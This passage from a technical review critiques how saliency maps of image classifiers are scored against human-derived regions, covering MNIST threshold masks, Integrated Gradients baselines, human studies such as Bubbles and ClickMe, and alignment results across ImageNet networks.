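As with the biased smile classifier, a low score doesn't mean the network ignored the proper evidence. Colour alone would give the right answer in about 10% of the random pictures, but the shortcut network was right in 46.1%, so it had also learned something about the digits' shapes. Vanilla gradients peaked outside the square in at most 6.3% of these pictures, and the colour matched the digit in about 10%. That leaves at least 30% or so in which the network gave the right answer even though the peak was on the square and the colour matched the wrong digit. In those pictures, the shape must have outweighed the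 colour.

### Keeping the square out of the region

The experiment works only if the mask comes from the original digit. The square is much brighter than the background, so applying a threshold of 0 to the altered picture would include the square in the "human" region, and peaks on it would count as hits. If the shortcut network's peaks fell on the square as often in the matching pictures as in the random ones, its pointing score would rise from 4.8% to about 98%, and the wrong model would score higher than the other network's 69.9%.

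A higher threshold would exclude some squares but not others. A common greyscale conversion adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue, so pure red becomes 76 and a standard orange becomes 173. With $t = 127$, the mask for a 0 would correctly leave out its red square, but the mask for a 1 would include its orange one. The shortcut network would then appear to use the right pixels for 1s and the wrong ones for 0s, although it used the square in the same way for both.

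Bang and colleagues evidently left the square out of the mask, since the shortcut network could not otherwise have scored 4.8%. This was easy because they had added the square themselves and still had the original pictures. They present explanation alignment as a way to find shortcuts without knowing in advance what to look for, but making the threshold mask requires that knowledge, even though the scoring does not. If the pictures already contain a bright mark when a researcher receives them, there is no clean copy to threshold. The researcher has to notice the mark and exclude it from the mask, which means finding the possible shortcut before any scoring is done.

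One partial remedy is to keep only the largest connected group of bright pixels. This would remove the square even if nobody knew it was there, because the square doesn't touch the digit and is usually smaller. But it would also remove the top bar of a 5 written in two separate strokes, and it would not remove a mark that touches the digit or is larger than it.

### Informative empty pixels

Even on clean pictures, the threshold rule can also leave out pixels that a classifier uses. A 4 with an open top differs from a 9 mainly in the gap between its arms. A stroke crosses those pixels in the 9, so the mask includes them, but they are black in the 4, so the mask leaves them out. Suppose a classifier separates the two digits by checking only these pixels, and an accurate saliency method always puts its peak there. The peak counts as a hit for every 9 and a miss for every 4, although the classifier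 uses the same evidence in both.

This may explain some of the misses in the coloured-square experiment. The network trained on random colours had its peak outside the digit in 30.1% of pictures, even though the square was uninformative and only the digit's shape could help. Since its peak was never on the square in the random pictures, most of these misses were probably on black background. Some could be noise in the gradients or peaks just beyond a grey edge, and others informative gaps, but the scores don't distinguish between these.

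Some saliency methods can't highlight an empty pixel at all. Integrated Gradients compares a picture $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually a black picture, and gives pixel $j$ the score

$$g_j = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

If both the pixel and the baseline are black, the first factor is 0 and so is the score, regardless of how the network uses that pixel. All the saliency then lies on non-zero pixels. With $t = 0$, relevance mass accuracy is 1 for any network that has some positive saliency, including one with random weights. The mask and the method agree perfectly because both treat black as the absence of information. Tan questions this, pointing out that a black baseline does carry information for a classifier that distinguishes black pictures from white ones. Tan proposes using the input for which the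 network is least certain of any class as the baseline instead.

Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, use other pictures from the dataset as baselines. If a pixel is black in a 4 and white in the baseline, its difference from the baseline is no longer 0, so the pixel can receive credit for being empty. They trained a network to over 99% accuracy on MNIST, and its maps for individual 4s often have strong positive values between the top arms.

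To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate for each pixel

$$h_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[g_j\,(y - \mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_f\, \sigma_y},$$

where $y$ is 1 if the picture shows the digit in question and 0 if it doesn't, $\mu_y$ is the mean of $y$, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the network's output and of $y$. Added up over all pixels, these values equal the correlation between the network's output and the correct answer. High values mostly follow the average outline of each digit, but some lie outside the strokes, such as in the centre of the 0 and inside the angle of the 7.

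The high value in the centre of the 0 comes from the pictures of 0s, not from other digits, which often have a stroke there. Inputs and baselines come from the same dataset, and swapping a picture with its baseline reverses the sign of $g_j$, so $g_j$ averages zero over the dataset and the term with $\mu_y$ disappears. The remaining term is proportional to the average of $g_j$ over pictures of 0s, where the centre is nearly always black. These maps are therefore good evidence that a network can use empty areas, although they don't show how often people do. They also require digits in similar positions. Lelièvre and Chen note that such a summary would make no sense for cats, which can appear anywhere in a picture.

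A feature that matters because it is absent is called a pertinent negative. Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a heart rate of 0, which is highly informative for a model that predicts heart disease. They include a test for it, using a small network built by hand so that its output changes by a known factor when certain features are 0. They say that explanation methods should ideally give such features a non-zero score. But they define the correct score as the change in output when the feature is set to 0:

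$$\text{correct score}_i = M(x) - M(x \text{ with } x_i = 0).$$

If $x_i$ is already 0, nothing changes and the correct score is 0. Methods can therefore achieve a low error by ignoring the absences that the test is about. Integrated Gradients and four other methods have an error of 0.000 on the handmade network, but with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients always gives an absent feature a score of 0. Its perfect result therefore doesn't show that it can detect a pertinent negative. It is easy to make the same mistake with pictures, since blacking out the gap in a 4 has no effect when the gap is already black. To find out whether the gap matters, one has to fill it and see whether the answer changes to 9.

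*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) avoids this problem with DFAX, a method that compares classes instead of removing pixels. For each pixel, DFAX estimates how common the observed value is among pictures that the classifier assigns to the same class, and subtracts how common it is among all the others. Suppose every pixel is either black or white, and a pixel between the arms of the 4 is black in 90% of predicted 4s and 30% of other pictures. In a predicted 4 where that pixel is black, it scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A corner pixel that is black in every picture scores 1 − 1 = 0. DFAX can therefore distinguish an informative empty pixel from an uninformative one, which neither the threshold mask nor a black baseline can do.

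DFAX uses only the dataset and the classifier's predictions, so two classifiers that make the same predictions get identical maps, even if one relies on the gap and the other on the crossbar. A high score for an empty pixel shows that emptiness there is typical of the class, but not that the classifier used it. DFAX also scores each pixel separately, although a gap is defined by the strokes on either side of it.

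### Whether a stroke and its absence are one cue

A defender of the threshold rule could reply that the black pixels in the gap aren't separate evidence. A 4 is open at the top when its two arms end without meeting, and the mask includes the ends of those arms. A person who relies on the open top would therefore be relying on something in the mask.

People plausibly see the stroke ends and the gap as one cue, but that doesn't make the scores valid. A saliency map assigns values to particular pixels, so it can mark this cue by highlighting either the stroke ends or the gap, and the threshold mask includes only the stroke ends. If the two are one cue, the region should include both.

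In the small grid, filling the two faint pixels at the top of the gap turns the 4 into a 9, while erasing the ends of both arms leaves a 4 with shorter arms. A method that measures the effect of altering pixels should therefore rank the gap above the stroke ends, but scoring it against the threshold mask would penalise that ranking.

A contour solves the problem for narrow gaps but leaves out the middle of a large 0. The convex hull, the area a rubber band stretched around the digit would enclose, includes the gap in the 4, the centre of the 0 and the angle of the 7. For the small 4, it contains 22 pixels instead of 13. Three of the nine extra pixels lie below the crossbar, where they probably matter less. The chance of a random hit rises from 31% to 52%, so this region needs the correction for area even more than the plain mask.

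### Pictures without a black background

Brightness identifies the object in MNIST only because every picture has a light object on a uniform dark background. On a textured background, there may be no suitable threshold. If a grey shape has an intensity of 120 and the bricks behind it range from 60 to 200, any threshold that keeps the shape also keeps the brighter bricks. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem with their textures because their software places the shape, so the shape's pixels are already known.

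Dark objects cause a more harmful error. In a photograph of a black dog on snow, the rule selects the snow. A classifier that identifies dogs by the snow would then score very well, and one that relies on the dog itself would score close to zero. Reversing the inequality fixes this picture, but not one of a husky, whose fur is black and white. Choosing the threshold automatically doesn't help either. Otsu's method, for example, splits the pixels into a darker and a lighter group that are each as uniform as possible, but it doesn't determine which group is the object or whether either of them is.

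In medical scans, brightness has a physical meaning that may have little to do with the diagnosis. On a chest X-ray, bone and metal are bright, and so is the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. If these letters look different in different hospitals, and one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can learn to use the letter as a shortcut. A threshold would include the letter in the region, just as it would include the coloured square. On a CT scan, software maps a chosen range of measured values onto the scale from black to white. The same tissue can therefore be grey in one exported picture and white in another, so a threshold that works for the first may fail for the second.

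Some diagnoses also depend on the dark parts of a scan. When air collects between the lung and the chest wall, an X-ray shows a dark area beyond the edge of the collapsed lung, without the fine lines that blood vessels leave in a normal lung. A radiologist recognises the condition from that edge and the missing lines. A mask of bright pixels would leave out the dark area, except for the ribs that cross it.

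## What people rely on when it is measured directly

Regions derived from bounding boxes, facial landmarks and intensity thresholds are guesses about what people rely on. To test a guess, a researcher has to give people the same task as the classifier and control or record what they see while they do it.

Different methods measure different things. An area is sufficient if people decide correctly when they see nothing else, and necessary if they fail when it is hidden. If a smile shows equally clearly in the mouth and around the eyes, both areas are sufficient and neither is necessary. People can also report which areas they think mattered, and an eye tracker can record where they looked, but neither their reports nor their eye movements have to match what the decision depended on. Someone might look at a dog's collar out of curiosity, recognise the dog by its ears, and outline the whole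 animal when asked.

| Method | What participants do | What the region shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random openings | Decide from randomly revealed parts | Parts that help people decide correctly |
| Shrinking crops | Name smaller and smaller pieces | The smallest sufficient pieces |
| Hiding a part | Decide without that part | Whether the part is necessary |
| Guessing games | Uncover parts for a partner | Parts that players consider useful |
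| Clicks on a blurred picture | Sharpen small areas one by one | Parts that people choose to inspect |
| Gaze tracking | Look at the picture | Where people look |
| Drawing | Outline what explains the label | What people report |

### A face seen through small openings

*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a method that covers a picture and reveals it only through randomly placed openings. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) applied it to ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. Forty-five students first learned the name, gender and expression for each picture. Then, working with the same pictures, a third of them named the person, a third judged whether the face was male or female, and a third judged whether it was expressive or not.

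The researchers split each picture into six layers, from coarse shading to fine edges. The coarsest layer stayed visible, and a grey cover with soft round openings hid most of each of the other five. Finer layers had smaller openings but more of them, so each covered layer revealed about the same area. The researchers set the total number of openings so that participants answered correctly in 75% of trials.

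For each layer, let $T_{ij}$ be the sum of the opening masks at pixel $(i,j)$ over all trials, and $C_{ij}$ the same sum over the trials with a correct answer. The map is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{T_{ij}}.$$

A pixel that makes no difference has a value of about 0.75, the overall accuracy. The region consists of pixels with significantly higher values. Each participant completed 1,000 trials, and the analysis uses the last 500.

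| Task | Openings needed | Eyes | Mouth | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | 33 | Both, in all layers | In all layers | Yes |
| Male or female? | 20 | Mainly one | Not in the finest layers | No |
| Expressive or not? | 15 | Neither | In all layers | No |

For smiles, these results support choosing the mouth in CelebA. They give less support to Bang and colleagues' view that saliency on the eyes is also valid evidence, since revealing the eyes did little to help people tell a happy face from a neutral one. Bonnar and colleagues don't discuss the cheeks, which the expression codebooks include for happiness. For gender, a whole-face mask is much larger than the area that helped people most.

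The region people rely on also depends on which expressions they have to tell apart. These participants only had to separate happy faces from neutral ones, and a person who also has to rule out surprise may need other parts of the face. *Transmitting and Decoding Facial Expressions*, a 2005 study of the six basic expressions, starts from the idea that if faces evolved to send clear signals, the information for each expression should overlap little with the others. A single "expression region" for all six would then be wrong for most of them. *The eyes are central to face detection* (Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the eyes matter most when people only have to detect a face.

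The number of openings is harder to compare across tasks. Guessing is right half the time in the two-choice tasks but one time in ten in the face-naming task, so reaching 75% correct takes more evidence in the naming task even if each face is equally clear.

Bonnar and colleagues also ran the experiment on a program that compared the revealed parts with stored pictures and chose the closest match. The regions the program relied on only partly matched the human ones, because people didn't always use the places where the pictures differed most. This is direct evidence that the area most informative about a label can differ from the area people use. A method such as DFAX, which finds pixels typical of a class, therefore can't replace human data.

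The faces in this experiment had the same orientation, lighting and hairstyle. In everyday photographs, people can often tell gender from hair and clothing, which the experiment had removed or made uninformative. A Bubbles region for gender therefore can't be applied to CelebA unchanged. The mouth result for smiles is more likely to apply, since hair has no obvious connection with smiling outside a biased dataset.

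### One area or both

Bang and colleagues left open whether people need every part of a region or only one. Bubbles can answer this, but the map it usually produces doesn't. Suppose the mouth and the eyes are each visible in half of the trials, independently. One participant recognises a smile from either area, and another needs both. When either participant can't tell, they guess and are right half the time.

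| Visible areas | Right, if either is enough | Right, if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth and eyes | 100% | 100% |
| Mouth only | 100% | 50% |
| Eyes only | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Average over all trials | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Average with the mouth visible | 100% | 75% |

Seeing the mouth raises accuracy by 12.5 points for both participants, and so does seeing the eyes. Their maps are identical relative to each person's average, but a model that used only the mouth would match what the first participant does and not what the second does.

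In a real experiment, the number of openings varies to keep accuracy at 75%, which helps somewhat to tell the two participants apart. The first would reach 75% with each area visible in 29% of trials, and the second would need 71%. But a participant who relied on one cue that was hard to see would also need more openings, so it is safer to sort the trials by which areas were visible, as in the first four rows, and compare the accuracies.

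### The smallest recognisable pieces of an object

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of object photographs that people can still recognise. According to Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology*, they showed thousands of online participants series of images, some made by cutting each image from a larger one and others by lowering the resolution at each step. A piece is minimal if people recognise it but mostly fail with anything slightly smaller or coarser.

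People can recognise a cup from its curved handle, and a face from just an ear or a nose (both examples are from the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Less than Meets the Eye*). Because the ear and the nose don't overlap, no single part of the face is necessary for recognising it as a face. The parts in a mask that includes both are therefore alternatives, and a model that relies on only one of them is doing something people can also do.

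Ullman and colleagues also found that a small change to a minimal piece can sharply reduce the share of people who recognise it. Overlap scores reflect such changes poorly, because trimming a strip covering 10% of a piece leaves an IoU of 0.9 with the original whether or not the strip contained the edge that made the object recognisable. Two saliency maps could therefore have nearly the same score even if only one marks enough for a person to recognise the object.

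A minimal piece shows what is enough for people to recognise an object, which may not be what they use when they see the whole object. The project's web page, *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, lists a 2020 follow-up by Benoni, Harari and Ullman, which reports that recognition of minimal images can continue to develop over seconds of viewing. People usually recognise a whole cup much faster than that, so they may use a different process to recognise a fragment. Rectangular pieces also can't show that two distant parts are together enough for recognition, because any rectangle that contains both also contains everything between them.

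### Games in which players reveal an object

Experiments with shrinking crops need many participants, because someone who has seen a whole cup will recognise its handle afterwards, so each person can judge only one piece of each picture. Games collect a whole map from one player instead. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduces Clicktionary, in which one player reveals parts of a picture and a partner tries to recognise the object. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) uses ClickMe, a much larger-scale game in which a neural network replaces the partner.

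The players choose what to reveal, so these maps start as reports of what the players think matters. The partner's answer provides a check that a drawing lacks, because a player who reveals useless parts does badly. When the partner is a network, though, the check depends on what the network recognises. Players who learn what works might come to favour parts that networks recognise easily, which would be a problem for maps meant to show how people differ from networks.

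Players agree fairly well about which parts to reveal. For 10,000 images, *Learning what and where to attend* compares the maps of two randomly chosen players using rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank all pixels in the same order. The average was 0.58. The maps were first blurred with a 49-by-49-pixel window to reduce noise from the game's interface. The blur allows for small differences in where people click, but it also hides real differences of that size, such as a preference for one eye over the other in a small face.

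In both Clicktionary experiments, the more skilled pairs, those that needed fewer revealed parts than the median, agreed with each other significantly more than the slower pairs did. Some of the disagreement among players therefore probably comes from clumsy clicking rather than differences in how they see the object. But the paper concludes that visual strategies do vary somewhat between people, and an average map can't show this. If half the players recognise a cat by its ears and half by its eyes, the average map marks both, even though no player used both.

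### Agreement between people as a ceiling

If two people's maps correlate at 0.58, it would be unfair to expect a model's map to correlate with a person's at 1. *Learning what and where to attend* therefore divides by the human value:

$$\text{normalised alignment} = \frac{\rho_{\text{model}}}{\rho_{\text{human}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, trains networks to imitate human explanations, which also makes them more accurate.

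The normalised score has no fixed endpoints at 0 and 1. *Learning what and where to attend* also compares maps by random players for different images, and these correlate at 0.18 on average, presumably because players click near the middle of most pictures, where the objects are. The paper uses this value in its significance tests but doesn't subtract it when normalising the score.

To estimate how much this could matter, suppose that each player's map is the sum of three independent parts: a pattern shared by all pictures (such as a preference for the centre), a pattern specific to the picture, and individual variation. The two published correlations then imply that these parts account for 0.18, 0.40 and 0.42 of the variance. A map with only the shared pattern, which is the same for every picture, would correlate with a single player's map at $\sqrt{0.18} \approx 0.42$. A map with both the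 shared and picture-specific parts would correlate at $\sqrt{0.58} \approx 0.76$. Both values would be higher if the maps were compared with an average of many players' maps, because averaging removes the individual variation.

| Map | Correlation with one player | Normalised | Correlation with the average of many players | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same map for every picture | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
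| What players have in common | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.72 |

Under these assumptions, a fixed map that ignores the picture could score 0.96 against averaged maps, which looks close to human level. Real click maps won't follow the model exactly, and rank correlations of sparse maps are less regular. Still, researchers who report normalised alignment should also report the score of a fixed map, as Zhang and colleagues did when they included the image centre as a baseline in the pointing game.

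The ceiling also depends on how many people contribute to each side. Clicktionary's agreement measure splits the participants into two random groups, correlates the groups' average maps, and repeats this 1,000 times. Averages are less noisy than individual maps. With a correlation of 0.58 between single players, the averages of two groups of $n$ players should correlate at about

$$\frac{0.58\,n}{1 + 0.58\,(n-1)},$$

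or 0.93 for groups of ten. A paper could therefore truthfully report that people agree at 0.58 or at 0.93, and the choice would change a model's normalised score by more than a third.

### Looking and clicking

An eye tracker records fixations, the points where a person's gaze rests while they view a picture. Researchers turn fixations into a map by blurring each one with a bell-shaped window and adding up the results. *BubbleView* (2017) presents a cheaper substitute that runs in a web browser. Participants see a blurred picture and click to sharpen small circular areas. Researchers then turn the clicks into a map in the same way, with the same amount of blur.

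*BubbleView* compares click maps with real fixations using the ordinary correlation coefficient and normalised scanpath saliency. For a click map $M$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and fixations at $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the latter is

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{M(x_k) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A value of 0 means people looked at places with average click density, and a value of 1 means they looked at places one standard deviation above that average. The measure is useful here because the paper can also account for how consistently different people look at the pictures in each dataset.

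Participants in one task took an average of 3.2 minutes to describe each picture, more than twice the paper's first estimate of 1.5 minutes. At that pace, ten descriptions of every picture in ImageNet's validation set would take about 27,000 hours, which helps explain the appeal of using existing bounding boxes.

For identifying faces, gaze and Bubbles highlight similar areas. Bonnar and colleagues note that eye-movement studies since the 1960s have consistently found that people mostly scan the eyes and the mouth, the same areas that helped their participants at every level of detail. But gaze data don't distinguish the parts of a face that attract attention automatically from the parts needed for the decision. If people look at the eyes out of habit while judging a smile, a gaze map will include the eyes even though they contribute little to the answer. A fixation also doesn't show how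 much of the surrounding area a person is using. Someone who looks at the tip of the nose can see the mouth well enough to notice a smile, but the resulting region would be centred on the nose.

The task participants are given affects gaze and click data, as it does Bubbles results. For the VQA-HAT dataset, Das and colleagues asked participants to sharpen parts of a blurred picture to answer a question about it. The resulting map can include a door that a person had to find before reading the sign beside it, whereas a box around the answer would leave the door out. If people view the picture without a question, their gaze shows what catches the eye, so the map doesn't explain a particular decision.

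### Regions drawn by hand

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked online workers to outline the areas that "explain" the object named in the label. Ten workers annotated each of 1,100 images from PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. The resulting maps give each pixel a value based on how many workers selected it, which preserves some of their disagreement.

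Turning such a map into a binary mask requires choosing how many people have to agree. Suppose nine of ten people select a dog's head, which covers 1,600 pixels, and five also select its body, which covers another 5,400. Requiring at least five people to agree gives a region of 7,000 pixels, while requiring eight gives only the head. The two masks have an IoU of 0.23, although they come from the same drawings.

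For living things, the annotators were more likely to select facial features than other parts. An object outline weights every part equally, so this is direct evidence against using an outline as the region people would choose for an animal.

Mohseni and colleagues measured the practical effect on 100 pictures of cats and dogs. They used Grad-CAM to explain a VGG-19 classifier and scored each saliency map as 1 minus its mean absolute error, first against the drawn map and then against the object's outline. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.896, but the way the drawn maps were made favours agreement. To correct for unsteady hands, Mohseni and colleagues removed everything outside the object's outline from the drawings. Both references are therefore zero at every background pixel, so saliency there lowers both scores equally.

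This clipping also removes any background an annotator deliberately included, such as the snow around a husky or the track under a train. The final maps can therefore show which parts of the object people select, but not whether people consider the background relevant. A researcher would need the original drawings to find that out.

Mohseni and colleagues also fitted a line to the two sets of scores. Its slope differed significantly from 1, and they infer that the drawn maps contain information that the outlines lack. The slope was 0.896, the same as the correlation. The two are equal whenever both variables have the same spread, and any noise then makes the slope less than 1, so random differences between annotators would be enough to produce this result.

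*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collected drawn regions for larger sets of pictures. Five annotators marked the areas they considered relevant in 3,454 photographs of men and women and 3,052 photographs of natural and urban scenes, and several reviewers then checked the regions. The paper doesn't report how closely the annotators agreed, so a model's score on these pictures can't be compared with the agreement between people.

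The other six datasets in the benchmark reuse annotations made for other purposes. For cats and dogs, Zhang and colleagues use the animal's outline as a proxy for a human explanation, arguing that it mirrors the areas an annotator might identify. The preference for faces that Mohseni and colleagues found suggests that it does not. The pet pictures are also labelled with 37 breeds, and the same outline is used whether a model has to tell cats from dogs or a Birman from a Ragdoll. Given the results with faces, people probably use different parts of the animal for these two tasks.

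### Ratings of finished maps

People can also judge a saliency map after seeing it. Mohseni and colleagues asked 200 online workers to rate from 1 to 10 how well Grad-CAM maps explained the objects. The ratings correlated at 0.428 with scores based on drawn maps and at 0.268 with scores based on outlines. Drawn maps therefore predict plausibility better than outlines do, but neither predicts it well, since they account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings.

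The published p-values are 0.002 for the larger correlation and below 0.001 for the smaller one, which can't both be right if the correlations come from the same number of pictures. If the correlations are correct and both come from the same 100 pictures, the difference between them is unlikely to be chance, because the two scores are so closely related. Williams's test, a standard test for this situation, gives a t-value of about 4.

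No participant rated any map below 3, even though several maps scored below 0.3 on both measures. The pictures for these low-scoring maps showed several instances of the object, and each map marked only one. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that the raters paid less attention to these maps. The raters may instead have been right, because one dog is enough to justify the answer "dog".

The raters were also more critical of maps that missed parts of the object than of maps that highlighted background. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), people who judged whether a saliency map aligned well with an object likewise accepted maps that extended beyond it more readily than maps that covered too little of it. IoU doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

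This tolerance makes shortcuts harder to spot, since highlighted background is often the first sign of one. It also means that ratings and overlap scores can differ even when both are measured carefully.

People's judgements of a saliency map also depend partly on how it looks. Zhao and colleagues showed maps as binary masks, contour lines and heatmaps, and the type of display had a significant effect on judgements. People were also more likely to judge a map well aligned if its values were mostly very high or very low. Mohseni and colleagues found that people rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, a difference that the measured errors did not account for.

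Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 trained participants for *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024). One of their six questions asked whether the explanation was consistent with how the participant would explain the predicted class, which comes close to asking for a human explanation region. Each explanation received five ratings per question, and the researchers kept the most common one because there was so little consensus. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, a program trained on the most common rating learns to predict 1, although three of the five ratings were neutral or positive.

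### Scans and digits

Experts also disagree about medical images, and the published region may not show it. One dataset in *Saliency-Bench* consists of CT scans in which up to four radiologists marked lung nodules. Zhang and colleagues count a nodule as present if at least half of the radiologists agree. Two out of four can be enough, so a map that highlights nothing there might match the judgement of the other two.

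Even when radiologists agree that a nodule is present, small differences in how they outline it limit the score a saliency map can reach. If one radiologist draws a circle 20 pixels across and another draws one 24 pixels across with the same centre, a saliency map identical to the first circle would have an IoU of $(20/24)^2 \approx 0.69$ with the second. For a lesion 100 pixels across, the same 4-pixel difference would give an IoU of 0.92. A low average score on small lesions is therefore hard to interpret without also scoring a second radiologist against the same outlines.

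Chest X-rays allow this comparison in principle. The CheXpert dataset has outlines drawn by radiologists, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saporta and colleagues that used such outlines to benchmark saliency methods. But the outlines mark where the disease is, which isn't quite the same as what the radiologist relied on. A radiologist who compares the two lungs before reporting a shadow in one of them has used the healthy lung as evidence, so an outline of the shadow is likely to leave out part of the basis for the decision. Gaze tracking would record the look at the healthy lung, but a gaze map is likely to cover too much, because it would also include routine checks of the heart and ribs that had no effect on the diagnosis.

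The digit masks have not been tested in a comparable way in the work that uses them. Bang and colleagues tested networks against the bright pixels of MNIST but didn't ask people to identify digits from parts. Bubbles would be a good method for this. Participants could decide between 4 and 9 while seeing only a few random areas of the digit, and the resulting map would show whether the gap at the top of the 4 helps them.

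The colour of the cover would affect the result. With a black cover, an opening over the gap in a 4 looks the same as no opening, so the participant learns nothing from it. With a grey cover, like the one Bonnar and colleagues used, the opening shows a black patch, and the participant can see that no stroke crosses there. An experimenter who chose black would find that people don't use empty pixels, for the same reason that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline never highlights them.

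## Judging a model's reasons by its agreement with the region

Even a carefully measured region only describes people. To say something about a model, researchers compare its saliency maps with the region and draw a conclusion about its reasons. Bang and colleagues do this very directly. They write that models with high explanation alignment consistently rely on features that matter to people, while low scores indicate features "disjoint from human reasoning". The argument has three steps:

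1. The region contains what people rely on.
2. The saliency map shows what the model relies on.
3. Low overlap therefore means that the model decides for different reasons than people do, and high overlap means that it decides for the right ones.

The first step is doubtful for most annotation-derived regions, because experiments show that people often need much less than the whole object and that the useful area changes with the task. Measuring which region people use for the task would remove this doubt.

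The second step depends on the saliency method. Boggust and colleagues call the fidelity of saliency methods a critical area of research but an "orthogonal issue" to their own work. That is fair as long as people use the scores only to choose which pictures to inspect. If they also use a score to make claims about the model's reasons, any error in the saliency map carries over into those claims.

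The third step would be unreliable even with a perfect region and a perfect map, because overlap compares only locations, while a reason also depends on which feature is used at that location. Two drivers may look at the same traffic light, but one uses the colour of the lit lamp and the other, who is colour-blind, uses its position.

### The same boxes and 195 networks

To study what influences alignment scores, Bang and colleagues calculated them for 195 ImageNet classifiers, using ImageNet's bounding boxes as the regions. The networks have between 1 and 200 million parameters, and their accuracies span more than 25 points. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with vanilla gradients, for all 195 networks, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, for the 150 with convolutional layers. A developer could therefore report a much higher score by switching saliency methods, without changing the network.

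Some of this difference probably comes from the size of the salient area. The table shows the possible IoU scores for a box that covers 35.8% of the picture, the average for ImageNet objects.

| Salient share of the picture | IoU of a random scatter | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 16% | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.84 |

Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the threshold for vanilla gradients keeps about 16% of the pixels. Grad-CAM's threshold, half the maximum, can keep a larger area. The scores from 0 to 0.2 include the score a random scatter of pixels would get, so a low IoU with vanilla gradients may only mean that the map is noisy.

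Transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention to exchange information between them, scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues attribute this to the saliency method, because vanilla gradients often highlight rectangular patches in transformers but give more continuous maps in convolutional networks. They advise against comparing scores between the two types and suggest using saliency methods designed for transformers. The advice is sensible, but it implies that a low score can have a cause unrelated to the model's reasons. This cause was easy to notice because it affected a whole family of networks, whereas a similar error in a single network would look like a difference in reasoning.

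They also argue that averaging over many pictures makes up for one-off mistakes in the maps. This works for mistakes that vary from picture to picture. If the IoU has a standard deviation of 0.25 between pictures, its average over 50,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.001. But averaging does not reduce an error that recurs in every picture, such as the rectangular patches.

The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered less. The two measures gave similar rankings of the networks, with a rank correlation of 0.902, and Bang and colleagues consider them interchangeable for comparing networks. The order of networks with similar scores can still depend on the measure. CaiT, a transformer, and ResNeSt, a convolutional network, are both 85% accurate. ResNeSt has the higher IoU (0.07 against 0.05), but CaiT's peak falls inside the box more often (51% against 45%). The high correlation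 also doesn't show that either measure is right, because both use the same maps and boxes.

Some accurate networks had low alignment, and some inaccurate ones had high alignment. Alignment also varied between networks with practically the same accuracy:

| Network | Accuracy | IoU | Peak in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82% | 0.35 | 68% |
| RegNetX 3.2GF | 81% | 0.47 | 88% |
| RegNetY 1.6GF | 81% | 0.57 | 89% |

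Bang and colleagues conclude that these three networks reason differently. The evidence is weak for the two RegNets, because their peaks fall inside the box almost equally often and the gap in IoU could come from map size alone. If two maps lie entirely within a box covering 40% of the picture, and one covers 19% of the picture and the other 23%, their IoU scores differ by 0.10. The evidence is stronger for ConvNeXt because its peak also misses the box more often, though Grad-CAM may simply work less well on that network.

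Bang and colleagues tested whether well-aligned networks cope better with a new task, as might be expected if alignment measured whether a network reasons as people do. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, and fitted a simple classifier to each network's existing internal features using one example per class. Alignment on ImageNet did not correlate with accuracy on CIFAR-100. They suggest that alignment may not predict generalisation, or that CIFAR-100 doesn't require it, because its pictures typically show a single object. If they pooled transformers and convolutional networks, whose scores they consider incomparable, that could also have hidden a correlation within each type.

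Training experiments give a similar result. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks with masks of the features that experts consider important. This improved performance on shifted data, but how far the saliency moved towards the masks was not strongly related to how well the networks generalised. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a particular part of the image.

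### Context that people also use

If an accurate saliency map lies mostly outside the box, the model relies on the background. Its reason differs from people's only if people ignore the background.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers gain from backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. One test set shows each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and a second shows it on a background from a random class. Both sets have the same flaws from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a matching background helps. The table gives accuracy in percent for two ResNet-50 networks. Random guessing would score 11%.

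| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |
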